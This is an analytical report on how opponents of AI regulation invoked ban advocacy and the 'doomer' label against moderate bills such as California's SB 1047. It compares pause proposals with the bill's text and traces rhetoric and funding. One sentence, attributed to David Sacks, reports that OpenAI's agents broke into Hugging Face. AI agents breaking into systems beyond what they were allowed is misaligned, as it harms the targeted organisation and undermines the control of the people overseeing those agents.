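# How opponents of AI regulation used calls for a ban to discredit moderate bills, and how much it mattered

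## What ban advocates asked for and what SB 1047 required

The regulation of advanced artificial intelligence became a political issue in the United States in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT and then the stronger model GPT-4. People who worried about where such systems might lead made two kinds of proposal. Some publicly called for pausing, halting or prohibiting the development of superintelligence or of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. This report calls that position ban advocacy. Others wanted development to continue under rules such as safety tests, published safety plans, incident reports, audits or liability for harm, which this report calls moderate regulation.

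Investors, industry groups and officials who opposed moderate AI bills often responded to them by pointing to calls for a ban. They said that a bill about safety tests came from people who wanted to stop AI, or that it would end up stopping AI. They usually called those people "doomers", a mostly hostile name for people who think AI may cause human extinction. It is easy to show that opponents made this charge, but that does not establish whether it was fair or whether it kept any bill from passing. Judging its fairness requires knowing what ban advocates asked for and what the bills required, so this section compares the main calls for a halt with SB 1047, a California bill of 2024.

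### The calls for a halt

The best-known call is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key actor. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

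The signatories added that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute repeated that other research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. The letter also called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems, watermarking, an auditing system and liability for harm, most of which is moderate regulation. Because the letter called for both a pause and these measures, anyone who wanted to show that the two belonged together could quote it.

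Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, also signed. The total had reached 27,565 by early May, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 31,810.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He expected a superhumanly smart AI, built under anything like present conditions, to kill everyone on Earth. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI models), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone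 could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

The passage that drew the most anger concerns enforcement. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Yudkowsky added two notes within two days. In one he distinguished the lawful force behind every law and treaty from violence in the ordinary sense. In the other he denied that he had proposed nuclear first use and said he meant the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional strike. That is a fair reading of what he wrote, but he did propose that states bomb data centers in countries that had not signed the agreement, and he conceded that this would be extraordinary. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

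Advocates continued to call for a ban after the article appeared. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's research to outline a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same aim.

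PauseAI made the pause into a standing campaign. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The proposal that PauseAI (2024) published in October 2024 puts numbers on the ban. Nobody may train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety "can be guaranteed". A model counts as more powerful if it meets any one of these conditions:

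- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that measure training compute;
- its expected capabilities exceed those of GPT-4.

A treaty among all UN member states would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could approve or refuse both large training runs and deployments. The ban would be permanent if researchers never found a way to make such systems safe.

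In this proposal, PauseAI wanted individual governments to act before any treaty, and it named California in particular. It also listed liability for developers among the measures that "effectively slow down" AI. Liability is a standard part of moderate regulation, so critics who suspect that moderate rules are really meant to slow AI down can cite the proposal as evidence, at least of PauseAI's own motives. The group has since softened its language. PauseAI (2025) asked for a "temporary pause", although it kept the sentence about never allowing such systems, and in 2026 PauseAI described the pause as "an instrument, not our end goal".

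The most widely backed call for a ban is also the vaguest. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. Besides Prince Harry and Hinton, the signatories included Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000, and it later passed 70,000.

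The statement's supporters disagree about whether it is a ban. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that experts "want to ban it". It also quotes Russell, who says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text uses the word "prohibition", which is enough to make it ban advocacy. But the signatories aimed at a kind of system that no company claimed to have built at the time, and they named no compute threshold, so a great deal of frontier development could continue under it.

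### Pauses with and without a trigger

An unconditional pause starts immediately, or at a fixed model size, regardless of test results. A conditional pause starts only after a specified trigger, which might be a model proving in a standard test that it can copy itself to other machines and keep running without human help. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty with a conditional pause, which would start once AI safety institutes judged the risks, including loss of control, to be unacceptable.

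Unconditional and conditional pauses differ in their burden of proof. An unconditional pause requires the developer to show that a system is safe before continuing, while a conditional pause requires the developer to stop only if evidence of danger appears. The 2023 letter, Yudkowsky's article and PauseAI's proposal all call for an unconditional pause. A proposal with wording like "until we know how to build them safely" is still unconditional, because the wording sets a condition only for ending the ban.

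People who want AI risk taken seriously disagree about whether a conditional or an unconditional pause is better. A conditional pause should attract more support, because few people will defend building a system that has just failed a safety test. It also gives safety researchers stronger models to study before work stops. An unconditional pause is easier to explain, harder to game, and less likely to come too late.

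### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses passed it that August, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations of computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) came under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. PauseAI's compute limit is a tenth of the bill's main threshold and has no minimum cost.

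The bill's duties all depended on its definition of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other comparably serious harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

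These are catastrophic risks, meaning mass casualties or very large damage short of extinction. Existential risks are those of human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Wiener drew this distinction when Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, objected that the bill dealt with hypothetical existential risks. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied that the bill addressed harm that was "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)" and that existential risks "are not the focus of this legislation".

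The bill's text partly supports him. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in it. But developers would have had to report it if a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) escaped, or if a model's unprompted behavior raised the risk of critical harm. Their safety plans would also have had to consider whether a model could help to create another covered model in a dangerous way. People who fear extinction worry about these things. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opens with a statement in which current and former employees of AI companies list risks, ending with human extinction. A legislator could vote for the bill without believing that AI might cause extinction, though those who did believe it also had reasons to support the bill.

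Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state Attorney General on request.

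SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, a standard from negligence law that means taking the precautions a careful developer would. A court could weigh the quality of a company's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models. This was much less strict than the guarantee of safety PauseAI asked for, or the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard in the 2023 letter.

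Critics called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch". It applied to the training of a covered model and any copies "controlled by a developer". Wiener told Lofgren that developers no longer had to be able to shut down an open model once other people had downloaded it. A separate clause required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers used.

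SB 1047 required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2026. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Employees and contractors could tell the state if they were concerned about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law, and the company could not retaliate. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry and the open-source community among others, would approve regulations and guidance but have no authority over individual models.

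SB 1047 contained no licence and no pause. Wiener reminded Lofgren that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licensing. The bill's closest provision to a ban barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This worked like a conditional ban on releasing a particular model, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce it. An earlier draft required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. These clauses are the best evidence in the text for calling SB 1047 a ban, but that argument also has to assume that careful developers could not meet the standard or would not dare to try.

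| Proposal | What has to stop | What lets work continue |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months, used to write shared safety protocols |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, 2023 | All large training runs, worldwide | No date or test given |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Training beyond GPT-4 or 10^25 operations | Guaranteed safety and an international agency's approval |
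| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| California Legislature, SB 1047 | Release of a covered model that poses unreasonable risk | Reasonable care, which the developer assesses first |

### One model under both regimes

Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $200 million on computing power for a single training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 covers the model, so before training the laboratory must secure its systems, prepare for a shutdown and publish its protocol. It can then start training without state approval. When the model is ready, the laboratory must test it and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

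If the tests show that the model gives real help with making a pathogen, well beyond what public sources offer, the laboratory cannot release it in that state. It can keep studying the model, add safeguards, test again, and release it once the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. It must file its signed statement within 30 days of release. If it breaks the rules and people die as a result, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, here $20 million, and up to 30 percent, or $60 million, for a later violation. The laboratory could also owe damages.

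The 2023 letter would have delayed the same run by at least six months, however good the laboratory's safety plan. The run would use thirty times the compute allowed under PauseAI's proposal, and would need both an agency's approval and a guarantee of safety that no developer can now give. Yudkowsky would shut down the cluster itself. The 2025 statement would stop the run only if the laboratory was trying to build superintelligence. A conditional treaty would allow the run to start and would halt it only if the risk was found to be unacceptable.

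SB 1047 would have come close to a ban for a model that kept failing its tests. The laboratory would have had to keep a $200 million product off the market for as long as the risk stayed unreasonable, though it could still have begun training its next model.

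## How "doomer" became a political label

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. Barry Popik, who collects early uses of American expressions, found few examples before 2005. That year the word spread through internet forums about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon peak and then decline. On 23 February 2005, a forum member invited others to sort the best-known posters into optimists, moderates and doomers. Optimists expected no effects from the decline of oil, moderates expected serious effects that people would live through, and doomers thought the human race was finished.

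Forum members were already arguing about the word that year. One wrote a post called "Being a happy doomer". Another said an author was wrong to call himself a doomer, because nobody who thought effort was futile would have gone to the trouble of writing a book. The same objection applies to calling PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doomers. Both expect disaster if AI development continues, but they campaign for a treaty because they think governments can still prevent it.

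In September 2018 an anonymous 4chan user posted a cartoon character called Doomer, a depressed and hopeless 23-year-old, according to Know Your Meme's *Doomer* (2018). By the time people used the word about AI, it suggested a gloomy temperament as well as a forecast, so people could call a critic a doomer and dismiss the gloom without answering the forecast.

### Andreessen's essays of 2023

Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did more than anyone else in 2023 to turn the word "doomer" against regulation. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 6 June, less than three months after the open letter calling for a pause, argued that fear of AI was a moral panic and that various people were using it to demand new laws. He wrote it with politicians in mind, explaining that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023,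 *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

The phrase "AI doomer" predates Andreessen's essay, which links to an earlier newsletter about "the original AI doomer", but he gave it a large audience. The day after the essay appeared, Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, reported that he was attacking "doomers" in a 7,000-word manifesto.

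Andreessen used "doomer" very broadly. He applied it to people who think AI will decide to kill humanity, but also to people worried about hate speech and misinformation ("this kind of doomer") and about unemployment ("automation-kills-jobs doomers"). He said AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers were "paid to be doomers". These groups have little in common, and someone can fear losing a job to software without believing that AI will kill humanity. Andreessen knew the groups differed, because he remarked that people worried about extinction resented the shift of attention to social harms.

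Andreessen explained the push for AI regulation by comparing it to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Economists sometimes divide the supporters of such reforms into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in them, and "Bootleggers", who profit from them. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI threatens human survival, while the Bootleggers are chief executives seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms like theirs from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thought the Bootleggers usually won, citing the big banks, which grew after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to restrain them. He also said some apparent Baptists were really Bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them to attack AI.

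Under Andreessen's scheme, no support for regulation can count in its favor, because sincere supporters are treated as naive and the rest as greedy. He conceded that motives could not settle the matter and that he had to answer the arguments. On extinction, he argued that AI is math and code that people own and control, with no goals and no wish to kill anyone. Even if that is right, a criminal might still be able to use a model to make a pathogen. Andreessen treated this as a separate risk, and it was among the main risks that SB 1047 was meant to address a year later.

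The essay also tied the fear of extinction to the most extreme remedies. Andreessen wrote that believers wanted restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war, and he linked to Yudkowsky's article in TIME. He also called AI risk a cult. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected that Yudkowsky was "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and that Andreessen had presented Yudkowsky's extreme views as typical of the critics' whole position. Jacobs was not defending his own side, since he saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. His objection is largely right, because the signatories of the 2023 letter did not propose any bombing.

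In October 2023 Andreessen published a second essay, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed ideas he regarded as enemies of technology. The list, as quoted by 404 Media, includes "existential risk" alongside "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Safety tests and incident reports are ordinary risk management, so the list groups moderate regulation with a ban, without any argument that one leads to the other.

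### SB 1047 and the four forms of the charge

In 2024, opponents of AI regulation used these arguments against a particular bill, SB 1047. The doomer charge is the claim that a moderate bill grew out of calls for a ban on AI, is meant to serve that goal, amounts to a ban in practice, or will lead to one. These are four separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, criticized SB 1047 for who was behind it rather than for anything in it. Fortune (2024) reported in July that he had replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have funded much of the work on AI risk. Some supporters did have ties to those donors, but the bill's supporters also included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a youth group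 called Encode Justice. Even a complete list of supporters would not show what the bill did, because someone who wants to ban AI can also support safety tests.

From the New World, a newsletter, used "doomer" to attack the motive behind SB 1047. After quoting Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who opposed the bill, it offered to make explicit what it said she had only implied, that the bill would harm AI research in order to soothe "unscientific Doomer billionaires". But in the quoted passage, Lofgren objected that the bill had little evidence behind it, exposed open-source developers to liability for what others did with their models, used arbitrary thresholds, and dealt with risks that were the federal government's responsibility. None of these legal and technical objections concerned billionaires or a hidden wish to stop AI. Supporting the newsletter's accusation would require evidence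 of what the bill's drafters wanted, such as their drafts, letters or public statements.

The Nation (2024) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked in June 2024 whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". This charge is about the bill's practical effect, so it does not depend on who wrote the bill or why. A drafter with no fear of extinction could still write a law so costly that companies stopped building models, and an opponent could say so without mentioning doomers. The relevant evidence is about compliance costs, liability and how companies respond to them. The text of SB 1047 gives the charge only limited support, since a developer who took reasonable care would not have needed the state's approval to train or release a model.

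The remaining charge is that a modest rule today will lead to a ban later. Andreessen made the general argument in June 2023, when he wrote that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He was discussing rules about what AI systems may say, and his evidence was social media, where he thought any system for removing the worst content led governments and activists to demand the removal of more. Applied to SB 1047, the argument would be that a state able to demand a safety protocol will later lower the compute threshold, then require a license, and finally refuse to grant one. PauseAI's hope that liability would slow AI down gives this argument some support, but it doesn't show what legislators will do. A better test is whether states that pass moderate laws later tighten them, and whether supporters of those laws ask for a halt.

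The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the charges about origin and motive in early September 2024, after both houses had passed the bill and before the governor vetoed it. His *In Support of SB 1047* said that a supporter did not need to be "a Yudkowskyan doomer", worried mainly about a sudden leap in AI capability or about systems that improve themselves. Aaronson accepted the word for Yudkowsky and objected only to applying it to everyone who supported the bill. The bill's definition of critical harm supports his point.

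### David Sacks takes up the word

David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Donald Trump appointed as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (the "AI czar"), gave the label official standing. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant predictions that one company's model would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and then improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his argument that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. Sacks added that open models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost, that start-ups were building specialized products on top of the general models, and that people still had to give the models context and check their work. He also dismissed "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" as "as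 overhyped as AGI itself".

This was mostly an argument about forecasts, and readers could check it against events. It applies to only one route to catastrophe, in which one company gets far ahead of the others. Competition among five companies makes that less likely, but it does not make any of their models safer, and it may leave each company less time for tests. The argument also doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model that is only as good as its rivals.

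Two months later, Sacks criticized Anthropic, which builds the Claude models and has often supported regulation. Replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of its founders, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported on 14 October that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

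Sacks was accusing Anthropic of acting for profit. A company that wants regulatory capture wants AI development to continue with fewer competitors, and a ban would destroy its business. So if Sacks was right about Anthropic, the state bills he blamed on it were not steps toward a halt. His accusation is compatible with the doomer charge only under Andreessen's model, in which sincere campaigners raise fears and companies exploit them, and even there Anthropic would be a Bootlegger rather than a doomer.

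In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) described this as a network of groups funded by effective altruist billionaires. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who had traced more than $1 billion to a few donors. He argued that the money had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI, citing a survey in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

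The survey cannot show that donors caused the distrust, because China and the United States differ in their media, economies and politics, and any of these might explain the gap. Sacks would need evidence that Americans who saw the donors' campaigns came to trust AI less than those who did not. Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors according to Weiss-Blatt, replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also carried unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed.

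Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised a more damaging objection when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, money spent on warnings about extinction explains little of the public's distrust. The broad use of "doomer" hides this, because once a worker who fears unemployment counts as a doomer, the donors who paid for those warnings can seem to have created the worker's fear too.

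The phrase caught on among investors. *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, an issue of the start-up newsletter TWiST Ticker, covered groups that pay influencers and other content creators to spread warnings about AI. It used the term more carefully than Sacks had, noting that the warnings were about superintelligence and human survival rather than jobs.

### State laws, data centers and "shut it all down"

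At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks made the same complaint about state legislatures. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, quoted his worry that America could lose to China "if we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states". According to Bove, Sacks linked the "fit of pessimism" he feared to overregulation in general and to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal the previous December for a moratorium on building data centers.

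Sacks grouped a moratorium on data centers with a large and varied body of state law. The moratorium would ban construction of the facilities that train and run AI models, but a state law requiring a company to publish its safety plan would not. His figure of 1,200 laws was also hypothetical, not a count of laws in force. He had a reasonable point that many conflicting rules are burdensome, but they would be just as burdensome if every state legislator were enthusiastic about AI. The pessimism was not limited to one party either. Bove noted that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had also asked for limits on data centers.

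Sanders went further in August 2026. *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Sanders had written to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, demanding that they pause AI development and warning that the Senate would act if they did not.

Sacks was then arguing with Amodei about a much narrower proposal. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had backed an oversight body for AI modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that traces Sacks's quarrel with the company back to a podcast in May 2025, quotes him calling the proposed body a "DMV for AI". The DMV is the state office where Americans wait in line for driving licenses,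 and Sacks expected testing and approval to delay every model in the same way while China moved ahead.

This is a serious version of the charge about practical effect because it is tied to a specific rule that would cause the delay. A body that must approve each model can hold up all of them if it has too few staff. The argument does not apply to SB 1047, which required no approval, or to a law that requires only published plans and incident reports. Sacks also said the idea repackaged what Amodei "has always wanted", which is again an argument about motive.

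In September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed with him. Sacks told them to go ahead rather than calling this a doomer plan. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had left his White House post in March and now chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He objected to what the companies wanted in return, which he described as an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability.

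Sacks wrote in his reply that slowing down would make room for "a more intelligent conversation about regulation than Bernie Sanders' 'shut it all down.'" The phrase "shut it all down" also appears in the headline of Yudkowsky's 2023 article. Here Sacks distinguished Amodei's proposals from a ban and left some room for regulation in between. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes the rest of the post, in which he argued that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July, it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. He added that if the companies refused to slow down on their own, the public would know that they had made "just another bid for regulatory capture". On the conservative site Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) stressed that the companies did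 not need Washington's permission.

Sacks was less patient a day later, when he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic." According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he said it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity", and that Amodei should explain how to make the technology safe or let someone else lead. Sacks was now treating Amodei as a sincere believer in catastrophe, though he had accused Anthropic for almost a year of spreading fear for profit. The two accusations do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can profit from a sincere belief, but they require different evidence, and Sacks switched freely between them.

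### Where the word itself appears

Several of the remarks that people now associate with the word "doomer" do not contain it. The table separates each speaker's quoted words from the wider accusation.

| Date | Speaker | Target | Wording in the quoted remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen | People who fear extinction, harmful speech or job losses | "doomers" |
| 2024 | From the New World | Wealthy backers of SB 1047 | "Doomer billionaires" |
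| August 2025 | Sacks | Forecasts of a runaway AI | "Doomer narratives" |
| October 2025 | Sacks | Anthropic and state regulation | "fear-mongering" |
| November 2025 | Sacks | Effective altruist donors and the groups they fund | "Doomer Industrial Complex" |
| January 2026 | Sacks | State AI laws | "fit of pessimism" |
| September 2026 | Sacks | Anthropic and OpenAI | "regulatory capture" |

In 2023, Andreessen stretched the word "doomer" from fears of extinction to concerns about jobs and online speech. Sacks then extended the accusation to state legislators and a company that builds frontier models, though he mostly used other words. Journalists often supplied the word themselves. Bove introduced the Davos remarks with a description of the "AI doomer mindset", and Asianet Newsable's headline placed Amodei amid "Growing Doomerism". Counting only uses of the word therefore misses some instances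 of the accusation, but counting every complaint about fear or overregulation includes cases where nobody made it.

### The attack on Altman's home

The label also appeared in crime reporting. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported the case in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, under a headline that called him an "AI doomer".

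The suspect had a limited connection with PauseAI. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports PauseAI's statement that he had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. The Decoder (2026) described Weiss-Blatt's findings, which included a message that it was "time to actually act". A moderator had warned him that calls for violence would get him banned from the forum.

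Critics of the movement blamed its language. Fortune (2026) quoted a warning that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" could radicalize anxious young people even without any call for violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cautioned against conflating violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. Andreessen had blurred that distinction in 2023, writing that the people he called Baptists were "already calling for physical violence". Yudkowsky had in fact proposed that states enforce a treaty by military means, which is different from an attack by a private citizen.

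The accusation after the attack was about pause groups and talk of extinction, so it does not show that opponents of moderate bills used the crime to argue against a rule on safety tests or incident reports. It does not belong among the examples of the doomer charge.

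## The opponents' case that moderate bills belong to a movement to stop AI

Some opponents of SB 1047 called its supporters doomers, but they also looked into who had helped write the bill, who paid those people, and what else the same donors funded. They concluded that SB 1047 came from a movement that wanted to stop AI, and that legislators should not take the bill's modest text at face value.

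Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose figures David Sacks later used, gathered the most material for this case. In *2024*, her review of the year for Techdirt, she counted $1.6 billion in effective altruist funding for hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. She described a top-down movement that depended on a few billionaires and listed its most restrictive proposals, including one for a 20-year pause.

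In August 2024, the libertarian magazine Reason published *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, which tied SB 1047 to the funding of a movement that had "pushed to pause AI research." The article put that funding at hundreds of millions of dollars and blamed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit funded by the movement's donors, for swaying lawmakers with one-sided stories.

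Dean Ball made the most detailed case about the bill itself in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted it "in all but name", and that doomers had led almost all the groups working on AI policy when ChatGPT appeared. He expected the bill to lead to the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI" because many effective altruists see open-source AI as a threat to all life.

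None of the three articles sets out the whole argument step by step, but together they support this version of it:

1. The sponsors of SB 1047 share funders and staff with groups that want a ban.
2. Groups that share funders share aims.
3. A sponsor's aims predict how officials will use a law and how legislators will extend it.
4. Legislators should therefore judge SB 1047 as a step toward a ban, even though its text contains none.

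The argument explains why a mild text did not reassure these opponents. Each premise is also a claim that evidence can support or undermine.

### The money and the people

The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three co-sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it and often help write it. Ball reported that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's grant-maker, now called Coefficient Giving. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Open Philanthropy has also funded the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter is the best-known call for a pause.

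The other two sponsors fit the argument less well. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, called Economic Security's national organization a "generic progressive nonprofit" that wanted a public computing cluster for academics and had its wish list added to the bill. Encode Justice, the youth group, has a documented tie to ban advocates. In October 2023 it and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which asked for three federal policies, including licensing. Licensing goes further than anything in SB 1047, but it lets licensed companies continue to build AI.

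There is less evidence of shared staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a decade of grants had created a pipeline of people into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government, so many of them went to work for the companies that ban advocates want to stop. Weiss-Blatt named one campaigner, Jeffrey Ladish, who belonged to three groups and wanted the government to prevent the release of Meta's Llama 2 model. None of those groups sponsored SB 1047.

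About $780 million of the $1.6 billion came from Open Philanthropy under three headings, one for AI and two for global catastrophic risks, which include biological threats. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) put Open Philanthropy's grants to AI safety research at $336 million. Another $665 million of the total was the Future of Life Institute's proceeds from a single gift of cryptocurrency. That figure is income, so it does not measure spending on campaigns.

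The Future of Life Institute called for a pause but did not sponsor SB 1047, and after its windfall it hardly needed Open Philanthropy's money. The Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, and its $10 million is less than 1 percent of Weiss-Blatt's total. The total shows that people worried about AI had a great deal of money, but not that the same people controlled the money for the bill and the money for the pause letter.

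The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gave a larger figure in 2026, claiming that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. That total is useful here only if it separates grants for ban advocacy from the donors' other grants. Coefficient Giving has pointed out that philanthropists spent roughly $9 billion to $15 billion on climate risk in 2023 alone, far more than they spent on AI safety.

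### Whether shared funders mean shared aims

Open Philanthropy has also paid for research at OpenAI and Anthropic on how to make AI systems do what people intend, as Roytburg noted. Those companies don't share the aims of the campaigners who demand that they stop, so a shared funder does not imply a shared aim. Ball reported that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that want cities to allow more housing, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. He offered this as evidence of a long relationship between Wiener and effective altruists, but it also shows that one donor can support very different projects.

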